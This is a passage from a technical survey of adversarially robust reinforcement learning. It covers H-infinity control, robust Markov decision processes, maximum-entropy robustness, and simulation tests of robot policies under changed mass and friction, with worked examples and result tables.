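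Finding such a controller means solving a game in which the controller tries to keep the errors small and an opponent tries to enlarge them, with a penalty on the opponent proportional to the square of each disturbance. Morimoto and Doya added the opponent's penalty to the policy's reward, so that the policy is rewarded for the disturbances it withstands, and trained an actor, a disturber and a critic together. On a linear version of the pendulum-balancing task, the algorithm learned a solution close to the exact H-infinity solution.

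They then trained on the harder task of swinging a pendulum up from below, with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the mass was raised to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust policy still swung the pendulum up, but the ordinary one did not. On the original pendulum, the ordinary policy needed fewer swings. Like the later experiments, this small test changed the mass and friction in a way the disturber had not been built to imitate.

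### A policy that gains tolerance in one direction and loses it in another

The smallest problem of this kind can be solved by hand. The state is a single number x, which the policy should keep near zero, and

x′ = ax + bu + δ.

Here u is the action, a sets how quickly an error grows if nobody corrects it, and b is the strength of the motor. Each step costs x² + u². The best policy has the form u = −Kx, so only the gain K is left to choose. Let a = b = 1, and let the adversary pay 4δ² for a disturbance δ. (Papers on H-infinity control write this price as γ², which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

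Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derive the solution for systems of any size. In this case their formulas reduce to

M = 4P / (4 − P), P = 1 + M / (1 + M), K = M / (1 + M).

P is the cost starting from x = 1. M is the cost when the policy's action would bring the state to x = 1 but the adversary has yet to move, so it is larger. Solving the first two equations gives P = 1.758 and M = 3.137, so K = 0.758. Without an adversary, M and P are both 1.618 and K = 0.618, so the adversary makes the policy correct errors more forcefully.

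A policy tolerates a shift in a or b if x still decays to zero, which requires a − bK to lie between −1 and 1. The table applies this test to three policies, including one trained against a weaker adversary, whose penalty is 16δ². The cost in the last row is the average per step in the nominal environment, with random noise of variance 1.

| | No adversary | Price 16 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
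| Gain K | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Largest a tolerated, with b = 1 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Largest b tolerated, with a = 1 | 3.24 | 3.09 | 2.64 |
| Largest factor tolerated on a and b together | 2.62 | 2.84 | 4.14 |
| Nominal cost | 1.618 | 1.621 | 1.673 |

Training against the stronger adversary makes the policy more robust to a system whose errors grow faster, but less robust to an overpowered motor. With b = 3 and x = 1, the ordinary policy's correction moves the state to −0.85, and the swings die out. The adversarially trained policy corrects harder and moves the state to −1.27, so the swings grow. The lower limit on a also gets worse, rising from −0.38 to −0.24.

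The third row of tolerances explains the pattern. Against the trained policy, the most harmful disturbance is δ = 0.784(x + u), which is equivalent to multiplying both a and b by 1.784. The policy is in effect trained on that shift, and its tolerance to it grows by more than half. A larger a alone resembles that shift somewhat, but a much larger b does not. At x = 1, the adversary adds 0.19, while raising b from 1 to 3 adds −1.52, eight times as much and in the opposite direction.

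None of this contradicts the guarantee. Adversarial training lowers g from 1.90 to 1.66, which raises the model error that the small-gain theorem permits from 0.53 to 0.60 times the combined size of x and u. The theorem therefore covers larger changes in both parameters, up to 0.60 in either a or b. But b = 3 lies far outside that range, where adversarial training can help or hurt. Researchers often test on large held-out shifts, usually without checking whether they fit the budget, so this example suggests that results will differ from one shift to another.

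The stronger adversary raises the cost under ordinary conditions by 3.4%. The weaker adversary raises it by only 0.16%, about a twentieth as much, yet achieves about a fifth of the widening in a. Lee and colleagues prove bounds that show the same pattern for larger systems. Once the adversary is weak, doubling the penalty on disturbances cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. Their upper bound on the cost also grows when the controls can move the system only weakly. They also simulated a Boeing 747 in level flight under noise whose average drifted slowly up and down, a disturbance not chosen to be harmful. Their adversarially designed controller beat all three standard designs, and under plain noise it did about as well as the controller designed for plain noise.

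### Choosing the worst case separately in every state

Operations researchers study the same game under the name *robust Markov decision process*. The designer knows only that the true dynamics lie somewhere in an uncertainty set, and seeks the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces such models back to 1973. Most of the useful theorems about them assume that the set is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary may choose the dynamics in each state independently of its choices in other states. In a stricter version, it may also choose separately for each action. Stanton's budget has this stricter form because it limits δ(s, a) at each state and action and places no joint constraint on the disturbances at different states.

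Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because, once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary control problem. Its action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and its reward is the policy's loss. The usual algorithms then find the worst case, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor. Grand-Clément shows that if the set of permitted dynamics is also convex, so that it contains any blend of two of its members, the policy needs no memory and it does not matter which player commits first. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the loss of the update that reduces the error with each pass.

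Real shifts are seldom rectangular. A floor has one friction coefficient, and a cart has one drag, whatever it is doing. Suppose the cart must speed up and then stop at a mark, and its drag is either 0.1 or 0.5. At a velocity of 1 and with a force of 2 in either direction, the low-drag cart gains 0.095 in velocity per step when speeding up and loses 0.105 when braking. The high-drag cart gains 0.075 and loses 0.125. A rectangular adversary can impose high drag while the cart speeds up and low drag while it brakes, so the policy trains on a cart that gains 0.075 and loses 0.105, which neither real cart does. The policy will then brake earlier than either real cart requires.

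This is the main theoretical reason to expect a general adversary to make a policy too cautious. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) gives it as the reason for several weaker forms of rectangularity. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise describes sets built from a few underlying parameters as narrower and less conservative.

One compromise describes all the transitions as fixed mixtures of a few shared factors, each of which the adversary may vary. Grand-Clément shows that if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, the worst-case calculation gives the same result as if the adversary had chosen separately in every state, even though the shared factors seem to resemble friction, a single quantity that affects many states. Each factor is a distribution over next states, and the adversary does the most harm by making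 every factor favour bad states, wherever the policy is now, so sharing the factors doesn't weaken the adversary.

A policy can also learn about a lasting shift from experience, which it can't do if an adversary keeps changing the shift. Grand-Clément's example amounts to a choice between two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the player then returns to the start. The player doesn't know which button is the good one, but it never changes. Without memory, the best policy is to press at random, and with a discount factor of 0.99 its return is 24.9. A policy with memory presses at random once and then knows which button to press, for a return of 49.3. If an adversary could swap the buttons before every press, memory would not help and the best possible return would be 24.9. The policies that Pinto, Tessler and Stanton trained react only to the current state, so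 they could not have used this information anyway.

The linear adversary that Stanton and colleagues preferred is constrained by more than its budget. The same 154 weights produce the disturbance in every state, so a weight that hurts the policy at take-off may help it on landing. Projection onto the ball weakens this link between states but does not remove it. This constraint could be another reason the linear adversary worked better than following the critic's gradient separately at each state.

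### How much data a robust policy needs

All these results assume that somebody knows the nominal dynamics. A learner has to estimate them from samples, and the errors in the estimate add to the uncertainty about the shift. Li, Ren and colleagues, in *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model*, asked how many samples are enough. Their method draws N samples of the next state for every pair of state and action, builds an estimated model, and passes it to a program that solves the two-player game. They prove that the result is within e of the best worst-case return, with probability at least 1 − p, if

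N ≥ 8 (1 + L)² H⁴ D ln(8SA/p) / e².

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and D is the largest number of states possible at any one step. L measures how much the set of permitted disturbances changes when the estimate of the dynamics changes, and is zero if the set is fixed in advance.

Suppose a toy problem has 100 states, ten for each of ten steps, and two actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 10. Under the bound, about 8.3 million samples per state-action pair, or 1.7 billion in total, are enough to come within 1 of the best worst-case return with 95% confidence. If the adversary chooses separately for each pair from a fixed set, the factor D drops out and 170 million samples in total are enough. Both totals are probably far larger than necessary. For such fixed sets, the bound is comparable to those for learning an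 ordinary policy, so robustness itself need not require much more data.

Li and colleagues' framework also handles a disturbance that must be the same in every state, which is closer to a real change in friction. The adversary then has to act without knowing which state the game is in, so they use an algorithm developed for games with this kind of hidden information. Their bound is on the number of samples and does not include the computing time the game solver needs. It also applies only when there are finitely many states, so it does not cover the hopper.

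The proof depends on a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a next state for any requested state and action. Li and colleagues illustrate why with a two-step problem in which one state never occurs during training but can occur after the shift. They gave four methods 20,000 interactions each, and only the one that combined a generative model with a solver for the game consistently found the robust policy. Robust versions of two standard algorithms learned only from the states they visited, so they never encountered the missing state, and they did badly when the permitted shift was large.

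Stanton's buffer has the same weakness, since the critic's values near a fall are guesses if the hopper rarely comes near one. Pinto's physical pushes reduce the problem. Software simulators can usually start from any state, so a designer could also collect experience near falls on purpose.

### An adversary that can act only through the motors

Tessler and colleagues' adversary changes the action a to ã, so the next state is f(s, ã) instead of f(s, a). The nominal environment would have produced that same state under some action, so the adversary can stand in for a shift only if some action could have had the same effect.

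This is no restriction for the cart, because the motor acts directly on its only velocity. The heavier cart behaves like one whose motor has lost 0.63 units of force, and the extra drag has the same effect as losing 0.40. In Morimoto and Doya's pendulum task, tripling the mass cuts the motor's effect on the angular acceleration to a third and leaves gravity's effect unchanged, so a change in the motor's output could reproduce that shift too.

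With Tessler's setting of α = 0.1, an adversary in the noisy version that always chooses b = −a reduces the executed action to 0.8a. A 20% loss of motor strength, one of the changes Wei and colleagues made to the hopper, is therefore exactly at the limit of what this adversary can produce. Reversing a motor would require b = −19a, which is out of range for all but the smallest actions.

While the hopper is in the air, for example, its joint torques cannot alter the path of its centre of mass, because each torque acts on two body parts in opposite directions. Wind or stronger gravity does alter that path, so an action adversary cannot imitate either one in flight, however large its budget. Morimoto and Doya avoided this restriction by making the disturbance a separate input to the equations from the control.

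Researchers limit the adversary to disturbing actions mainly for convenience. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) points out that a full robust Markov decision process requires access to the dynamics, which is unavailable for many tasks. Disturbing an action requires only the ability to send one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also disturbs actions, with a separate limit on each component of the action. This smaller set of disturbances also has a theoretical advantage, because the policy guards less against states that no motor command could produce.

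### Robustness without an adversary

Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that a policy can gain some robustness without an adversary. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize reward plus the entropy of its actions, a measure of their unpredictability, weighted by a coefficient. A policy trained this way tends to learn many ways of doing a task, some of which may still work after the environment changes.

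Their theorem concerns episodes of T steps with positive rewards. The policy does not train on the reward r itself but on a pessimistic version,

(1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state.

Let J be the maximum-entropy objective for this version, which is the expected total of the modified reward plus the entropy of the actions. Eysenbach and Levine prove that T × exp(J) is a lower bound on the policy's return plus entropy under the worst dynamics in a certain set. With a constant reward and no randomness, the bound equals the ordinary return. Training raises J and therefore the bound. The logarithm makes the modified reward pessimistic because it penalizes a step with very low reward much more than it credits a step with high reward.

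The set contains dynamics that do not make the usual transitions too unlikely. Its budget covers the whole episode, so the adversary may make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For problems with a finite number of actions, the budget is at least T times the policy's average entropy. A more random policy is therefore robust to a larger set, and raising the entropy coefficient is a way to increase robustness.

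The theorem covers less than its title might suggest. If a policy trains on r, the guarantee applies to a different reward, whose pessimistic version is r, and not to r itself. Computing the pessimistic version requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless they are equally random everywhere. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics have finite entropy, which rules out noiseless simulators with continuous states, such as the standard hopper. The set of shifts it covers differs from those used in H-infinity control, and Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that a maximum-entropy policy may not be robust to the more conventional sets.

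In their simulations, protection depended on a large entropy coefficient. When they moved a puck in the middle of a pushing task, only the policy with the largest coefficient withstood the larger displacements. In a peg-in-hole task, they searched for the most harmful hole position. Both kinds of policy handled small displacements, only the maximum-entropy policy handled 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither handled more. They also repeated Tessler's tests with altered body masses, and maximum-entropy training with a large coefficient did at least as well as both of Tessler's adversarial methods.

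Stanton and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm. Their baseline without an adversary had an entropy coefficient of 0.2, so the entropy term may already have given it some protection. Any gain from their adversary is in addition to that protection, and they did not report whether a larger coefficient would have achieved the same gain.

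## Simulation tests on shifts left out of training

Few theoretical guarantees apply to neural network policies trained in small steps, and fewer still cover shifts that exceed the adversary's budget, so experiments are needed to determine whether training against one adversary helps in practice. In summarizing the literature, Nakanishi and colleagues note that such training also improves generalization to changes in friction and mass. That conclusion rests mostly on simulation studies that share one design.

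### The sweep and its score

The experimenter trains one policy with an adversary and another without, both in the nominal environment, then stops all learning and removes the adversary. The experimenter next multiplies the simulator's friction coefficients or body masses by a constant c, runs each policy for some episodes and records its average return. Repeating this for many values of c gives each policy a curve of return against c, with the nominal environment at c = 1. A robust policy's curve stays high even when c is far from 1.

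Stanton and colleagues compare such curves by the area under each one. This area is the integral of G(c), the average return at scale c, over the tested range, and they estimate it from a finite set of points. They then divide it by the area for ordinary soft actor-critic, so a ratio above 1 means an improvement.

Since minimax training aims at the worst case, the lowest return in the range might seem a more natural score. Two invented policies show the problem with it:

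| Mass scale | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of policy A | 500 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Return of policy B | 1,500 | 3,300 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 200 |

Policy B copes with far more than policy A, but both have a worst case of 200. The worst cases tie whenever the range includes an environment where every policy fails. The areas are 2,525 for A and 4,175 for B, a ratio of 1.65. Extending the range to a mass scale of 3, where both policies again earn 200, lowers the ratio only to 1.63. Environments where every policy fails add little area, so the area depends less than the worst case does on where the experimenter ends the range.

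The area has its own weaknesses. It is an average over a listed parameter, the kind of risk-neutral measure that Pinto and colleagues rejected as a training objective. It also rises when a policy improves equally at every value of that parameter. If adversarial training raised the return by 10% at every value of c, including 1, the score would be 1.10, although each shift would still reduce the policy's return by the same percentage.

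### Forces on the body

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies that the same algorithm had trained without an adversary. They first tested without any shift or disturbance. For the best policy of each kind, the returns were:

| Task | Ordinary training | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
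| Two-legged walker | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |

In the luckiest runs, the half-cheetah gained 7% and the walker 8% with adversarial training, while the hopper and swimmer lost about 1%. Averaged over all the runs, adversarial training did better on the four harder tasks, and the hopper's results varied much less from run to run. So the adversary helped the hopper mainly by making bad training runs rarer, which improves the reliability of training rather than tolerance of shifts.

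The researchers varied the mass of the torso, or of the pole in the balancing task, and separately varied friction for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah. They left the swimmer out of both tests because neither change affects it much. When mass changed, the adversarially trained policies kept clearly higher returns than the ordinary ones. As friction moved away from its training value, the ordinary policies' returns fell sharply, while those of the adversarially trained policies fell less. The researchers also varied mass and friction together on the hopper and half-cheetah, and adversarial training gave much higher returns for most combinations. They report these results in graphs and heatmaps and give no overall number for the size of the gain.

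The hopper's adversary learned to push horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. While the foot was on the floor, it pushed so as to counteract gravity and reduce friction. An upward force that reduces the load on the foot by 30% reduces its grip as much as lowering the friction coefficient by 30%. The adversary had therefore learned a disturbance much like one of the test shifts, although its training didn't specify changes in friction. This is the most direct evidence in the study that one kind of disturbance can substitute for another, but the result depended partly on the designers' choice to let the adversary act on the foot.

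The comparison lacks a control trained with random pushes. The ordinary policies trained with no disturbance, so the results cannot show whether the disturbance had to be adversarial.

### Interference with the motors

Tessler and colleagues tested their action adversaries on robot masses that never occurred in training. For the hopper, they also used this test to choose among five values of α, four ratios of policy updates to adversary updates and three ways of exploring. They trained five policies for each combination and ran each policy for 100 episodes. Because the test masses influenced the choice of settings, the hopper results are not a clean test on held-out shifts.

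The other tasks give a cleaner test because the researchers reused the settings from the hopper without further tuning. On most of them, both the noisy and the probabilistic versions beat ordinary DDPG. The main exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the hopper settings may not suit this task, or that an adversary with a tenth of the control is too strong for it.

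They also tested abrupt disturbances, in which a random action replaces the policy's own with some probability. This is weaker evidence for generality because the probabilistic adversary does almost the same thing during training, but with a harmful action instead of a random one, so the policy has already trained on a harder version of the test. The mass test is more informative, since the adversary never changes a mass.

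On most tasks, the adversarially trained policies also did better with no disturbance. Tessler and colleagues call this implicit regularization, meaning that the adversary makes the policy less likely to overfit its training conditions. The adversary may also help by increasing exploration. On the hopper, the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without added exploration noise, apparently because the adversary's interventions already made the robot try enough different actions. Either effect could improve performance at every level of disturbance, so some of the apparent robustness may just be the result of better training.

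### Five tasks and a noise control

Stanton and colleagues ran the broadest of the early tests. They trained ten policies per method on each of five tasks: the hopper, the two-legged walker, the half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. They then scaled all the body masses or all the friction coefficients. The ranges varied widely by task. The hopper's masses went up to roughly twice their nominal values, and the ant's went up to about sixteen times.

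The baselines included ordinary soft actor-critic and a control that replaced the adversary's δ with random Gaussian noise. Each method received the same amount of computation for tuning and had to use a single group of settings for all five tasks.

On the hopper, the walker and the ant, the adversarially trained policies earned higher returns over a wider range of both masses and friction coefficients. Their returns in the nominal environment also varied less between runs. Adversarial training did not appreciably slow learning on these three tasks, though it slightly lowered the final return on some tasks.

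The half-cheetah and the humanoid did not become more robust at the shared budget. Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing the largest ε that does not noticeably reduce the nominal return, which a designer can check without knowing the shift. On these two tasks, that rule produces policies much like ordinary ones, so it is safe but does not guarantee added robustness.

The half-cheetah result differs from that of Pinto and colleagues, who saw gains on that task with physical forces. One possible reason is that a half-cheetah's episode never ends early. A fall slows it, whereas a hopper's episode ends when it falls, so it loses all its future reward. The half-cheetah's estimated value may therefore have fewer of the steep places where δ has much effect. This doesn't explain the humanoid result, because the humanoid's episodes do end when it falls.

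The noise control supplies part of what the 2017 experiments lacked. The best noise scale was numerically equal to the adversary's budget, about 0.0067. If that is the standard deviation of each entry, a typical noise vector for the hopper's eleven-entry state has a length of about 0.022, more than three times the adversary's limit. Yet the noise helped less consistently than the linear adversary, probably because the adversary's perturbations are always chosen to lower the target. Where the critic's value slopes evenly, random noise raises the target about as often as it lowers it, so the effects cancel.

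### Why a linear adversary beat the critic's gradient

Stanton and colleagues compared the linear adversary with a gradient attack on all five tasks and both kinds of shift. The gradient attack computes δ directly from the slope of the critic's value. The linear adversary improved the area score most consistently.

This surprised the researchers, because gradient attacks are the standard tool for making image classifiers robust. An attacker on an image classifier has the correct label and can calculate exactly how the classifier's error changes with each pixel. A reinforcement learner can't calculate how the true return changes. It relies on a critic, which is trained to estimate values accurately at the states in the buffer but may be quite wrong about how the value changes between those states. The researchers therefore conjecture that the gradient often reflects the critic's errors instead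 of real dangers.

Suppose the true value falls by 100 per unit along the first entry of the state and is flat along the second. The critic has learned the first slope correctly but wrongly predicts a fall of 200 per unit along the second. A gradient attack of length 0.0067 then goes mostly into the second entry, lowering the critic's value by 1.50 but the true value by 0.30. A disturbance of the same length along the first entry alone would have lowered the true value by 0.67. Training against the gradient attack therefore trains the policy to resist a harmless change in the second entry, and exposes it to less than half the drop in true value that a disturbance of that length could cause.

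The linear adversary learns from the same flawed critic, but it uses the same weights in every state. So when the algorithm fits those weights, false slopes that point in opposite directions in different states largely cancel. If the critic made the same error in every state, that error would still distort the weights.

The experiment supports the choice of a linear adversary more firmly than it supports the conjecture, since the researchers did not measure the critic's errors. The linear adversary's advantage could also come from its fixed weights, which resemble a lasting physical change more than a new worst case in each state does. Repeating the experiment with a more accurate critic would help distinguish these explanations. If errors in the critic's slope cause the gap, the gradient attack should then do about as well as the linear adversary. Otherwise, the gap should remain. Stanton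 and colleagues suggest averaging several critics or regularizing the critic, but to improve the method rather than to test the conjecture.

### Did the tested shifts fit the budgets?

The minimax guarantee holds only for shifts that the adversary could have produced. None of the three early studies checked whether its test shifts met this condition, and a rough calculation suggests that many did not.

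When the floor pushes up on the hopper with twice its weight, the body accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared and gains 0.078 metres per second in one step of 0.008 seconds. If every mass doubles and the push stays the same, the body gains no speed because the push only balances the weight. To imitate this, the adversary would have to subtract 0.078 metres per second from the vertical speed in that step. If vertical speed has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, that is about twelve times the budget of Stanton and colleagues. Imitating even a 10% increase in mass would require about twice the budget.

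The action adversary of Tessler and colleagues has a larger budget. Multiplying every mass by 1.25 has nearly the same effect as cutting the motors to 80% strength, because the other main forces on the body, its weight and the floor's reaction, grow with its mass. The noisy version with α = 0.1 can't weaken the motors any further than that, so a still heavier robot is outside its budget.

The gains on larger shifts therefore need another explanation. A policy that has learned to avoid states where the value drops steeply may keep some of that advantage when disturbances are larger than any it trained on. Better training in general, as on Tessler's tasks, may explain some of the remaining gains. A designer can't use either explanation to predict how far the protection extends, so success on a heavier hopper is weak evidence that the policy will also work on, for example, a hopper with a delayed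 motor.

The choice of shifts also limits what the early studies can show. Apart from Tessler's random actions, they varied only mass and friction, and they varied these one at a time except in Pinto's heatmaps. Stanton and colleagues treat extra mass as a substitute for stronger gravity, but stronger gravity makes a robot fall faster and extra mass does not.

### Wider sweeps since 2025

Recent studies use the same design with more parameters. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* sweeps the walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately, each from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* adds joint damping and repeats its sweeps, without the adversary, every five rounds of training. The adversaries still need adjusting to the task. *UACER* (2025),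 which uses force adversaries on four simulated control tasks, tunes the force for each environment and caps it to keep the policy from collapsing.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) tested a single adversary on twelve combinations of task and parameter. The tests varied mass, friction and gravity for the hopper and the half-cheetah, mass and friction for the walker, motor strength for a reaching arm, and gravity and two masses for a pole on a cart. The physics stayed fixed during all training.

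The adversary alters runs generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data through many small corrections. The model learns to generate runs like those the policy produces, and at each correction the algorithm shifts the run's states in the direction that lowers the run's predicted return. The adversary's budget limits probability instead of distance, so it can make no run more than 1/α times as likely as before. With α = 0.1, a bad run can become at most ten times as likely, and the policy in effect trains on its worst tenth of runs.

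The method matched or beat the alternatives in nearly all the sweeps. The most informative comparison is with PolyGRAD, the algorithm it extends, which generates runs without making them adversarial. On the unshifted hopper, PolyGRAD's return was 3,347 and the adversarial version's was 3,280. The adversarial version did better when the physics changed, so a higher unshifted return cannot explain its gain. The walker result is less clear because adversarial training also raised the unshifted return, from 3,489 to 4,358.

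Very large shifts still hurt the adversarially trained policies on some tasks. Foffano and colleagues suspect that their model generates only runs that are plausible under the original physics, so the policy rarely encounters anything like an extreme shift in training. In theory, an adversary with a limited budget should have this limitation. They also found two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, surprisingly stable, which they attribute to well-tuned software. Comparing adversarial training with a weak baseline can therefore overstate the adversary's benefit.

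In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained policies to balance a single or double pendulum on a cart while an adversary pushed sideways on the pole. In a separate condition, they replaced the adversary with random pushes, a control that Pinto's experiments lacked. The adversary's reward is the ratio of the policy's cost to the squared size of the pushes, so doubling every push increases the reward only if the cost more than quadruples. They ran each method twenty times and removed the adversary before testing.

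On the double pendulum, the adversary clearly beat random pushing when the test was a constant sideways force, which resembles the disturbance the adversary applied in training. At a force of 2, the average cost was 0.62 with the adversary and 2.54 with random pushing. The adversary's advantage was uncertain when the test changed the masses of the two links, a different kind of shift. The average costs were then 0.89 and 1.28, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Random pushing also gave lower costs than a Pinto-style adversary in eight of the nine combinations of masses.

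The same experiment shows that varying one parameter at a time can miss weaknesses. The policy's cost stayed below 0.7 when the lower link's mass was halved or the upper link's was doubled, but rose to 6.17 with both changes together, far above the 1.65 of a policy trained by Tessler's probabilistic method. On the single pendulum, training with the general adversary had no clear advantage. Its cost in the worst combination of masses was 16.7, compared with 19.4 for ordinary training, 21.9 for a Pinto-style adversary and 39.2 for random pushing, but the results varied widely between runs. Lee and Lee note that only the double pendulum's episodes end when it falls, and suspect that an adversary matters most where a fall is hard to recover from.

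Most of these tests change constants already in the simulator, but Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, also changed the robot's build. Their method trains on recordings from two versions of a robot, one with restricted joints, and uses pessimistic predictions for the recordings from the restricted version. The method is therefore not purely a general adversary, but its results allow a comparison between a familiar kind of shift and an unfamiliar one. On the half-cheetah, mild new joint restrictions lowered the policy's score by 19%, while mild changes to the body's shape, which were absent from the recordings, lowered it by 42%. The researchers attribute the larger drop to unfamiliarity, though a "mild" change of shape may simply be harsher than a "mild" joint restriction. Two rival methods lost more under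 the changed shape, 62% and 79%.

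## Whether one adversary is enough

A policy that trains against one learned adversary may come to rely on that adversary's particular behavior. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to earlier work in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*. They found that a single adversary does not reliably make a policy more robust and can make it slightly less so. They instead proposed training a population of adversaries at the same time and picking one at random for each episode.

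### A robot that leans into the wind

In one published example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to cancel it by pushing north in that state. When the wind stops, the robot still pushes north and may fall over.

Adding noise to the adversary's choices helps little. Adversaries of this type usually draw each disturbance from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can cancel the value at its center, as before. If it is wide, successive gusts mostly cancel each other. Either way, the robot does not learn to handle a strong wind that blows from one side for a whole episode when it cannot know the side in advance.

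In a toy version of the problem, the robot chooses a sideways push a and the adversary chooses a wind b, both between −1 and 1, and the robot's loss is (a + b)².

| Robot's push | Loss with wind 1 | Loss with no wind | Loss with wind −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (leans against wind 1) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 (stays upright) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the adversary has settled on b = 1 and the robot has learned to push with a = −0.9, for a loss of 0.01. Switching to b = −1 would raise the loss to 3.61, but weakening the wind slightly, to 0.95, would lower it. An adversary that learns in small steps therefore stays at 1, and the robot learns to cancel the wind completely. If the adversary does cross to negative b, the robot adapts, and the two may keep switching sides indefinitely.

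### Pure and mixed equilibria

In a *pure* equilibrium, each player has one fixed strategy. The wind game has no pure equilibrium, because the robot's best reply to any fixed wind is to cancel it, and the adversary then does better with a different wind. In a *mixed* equilibrium, players may choose at random among several strategies. If the adversary picks a wind of 1 or −1 with equal probability, the robot's average loss is a² + 1, which is lowest when the robot stays upright (a = 0). Against an upright robot, the adversary can't cause a loss greater than 1, so neither player can do better by changing strategy.

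Vinitsky and colleagues claim that pure equilibria may not exist, citing Tessler and colleagues, whose one-state problem with a squared reward has no pure equilibrium in its noisy version. In that problem, however, the policy needs to randomize and the adversary does best by always playing 0, so a population of adversaries would not help. The wind example better supports using a population.

Minimax training can still work in the wind game, even though the game has no pure equilibrium. The upright policy has the smallest worst-case loss, and one adversary could teach it to the robot if the adversary always found the worst wind for the robot's current push. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the minimax problem has the same solutions with many adversaries as with one, so extra adversaries can help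 only by making a solution easier to find. In practice, whether one adversary is enough depends on whether a single neural network, learning in small steps, keeps finding the disturbance that hurts the current policy most.

### Swapping the adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this by running policies against unfamiliar adversaries. Each adversary can shift motor commands, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25 in either direction. The simulator clips the policy's and adversary's commands separately, since otherwise the policy could block the adversary's influence by keeping its own command at the limit. Each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it plays. Only random starting weights and noise in the updates make the adversaries differ from one another.

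After training, the researchers paired each policy with adversaries from other training runs, which had the same budget and differed only in their random starting points. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against adversaries from any other run. The return at the end of training reflected only the good scores, so it did not reveal this weakness. Policies trained against three adversaries did about as well against unfamiliar ones as against their own.

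The three-adversary runs might have produced weaker opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the same policies also did better when the physics changed. Another weakness of the comparison is that each score in the three-adversary test is an average over three opponents, which could hide one that does serious damage. A harder test would be to freeze each policy and train a new adversary against it, as Dong and colleagues later did.

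### Changed friction and mass

For the physics tests, Vinitsky and colleagues trained ten policies per method on the hopper, the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant. They chose training settings by measuring returns on a validation grid of torso masses and friction coefficients. They then ran eight held-out tests per task, in which some body parts had the highest friction from the grid and the others the lowest. The table gives the average return of ordinary policies and the percentage change from it with each of the other methods.

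| Task and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | −7.4% | +72.6% | +71% | +125% |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | +93.4% | +238% | +231% | +246% |
| Half-cheetah, validation | 5,659 | −1.2% | +4.5% | +11.7% | −32% |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | +1.3% | +8.1% | +14.6% | −35% |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | +0.2% | +1.5% | +1.6% | +6.4% |
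| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | +10.2% | +12.5% | +10.2% | +24.3% |

Most of the evidence for using a population of adversaries comes from the hopper. Training with one adversary slightly lowered the hopper's validation return but nearly doubled its held-out return. Training with three did far better on both. The percentage gains are large partly because an ordinary policy earned only 472 on the held-out tests. On the ant, the differences between one, three and five adversaries are too small to matter.

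The hopper's held-out average also combines very different results. On five of the eight tests, policies trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240, more than domain randomization did. On the other three they scored about 600, hardly better than ordinary policies, while domain randomization scored about 1,700. Two of the tests appear out of order in the published results. If their labels were swapped by mistake, the three failures are the tests in which the hopper's foot has the higher friction. Training against three adversaries would then have protected the hopper against one direction of change but not the other.

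On the half-cheetah, training against a single adversary barely changed the average return but made returns much less variable on all eight held-out tests. On one, the standard deviation fell from 880 to 290. Policies trained against populations of adversaries had a larger gain in average return, but their returns varied about as much as those of ordinary policies. A designer who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes might prefer the single adversary on this task.

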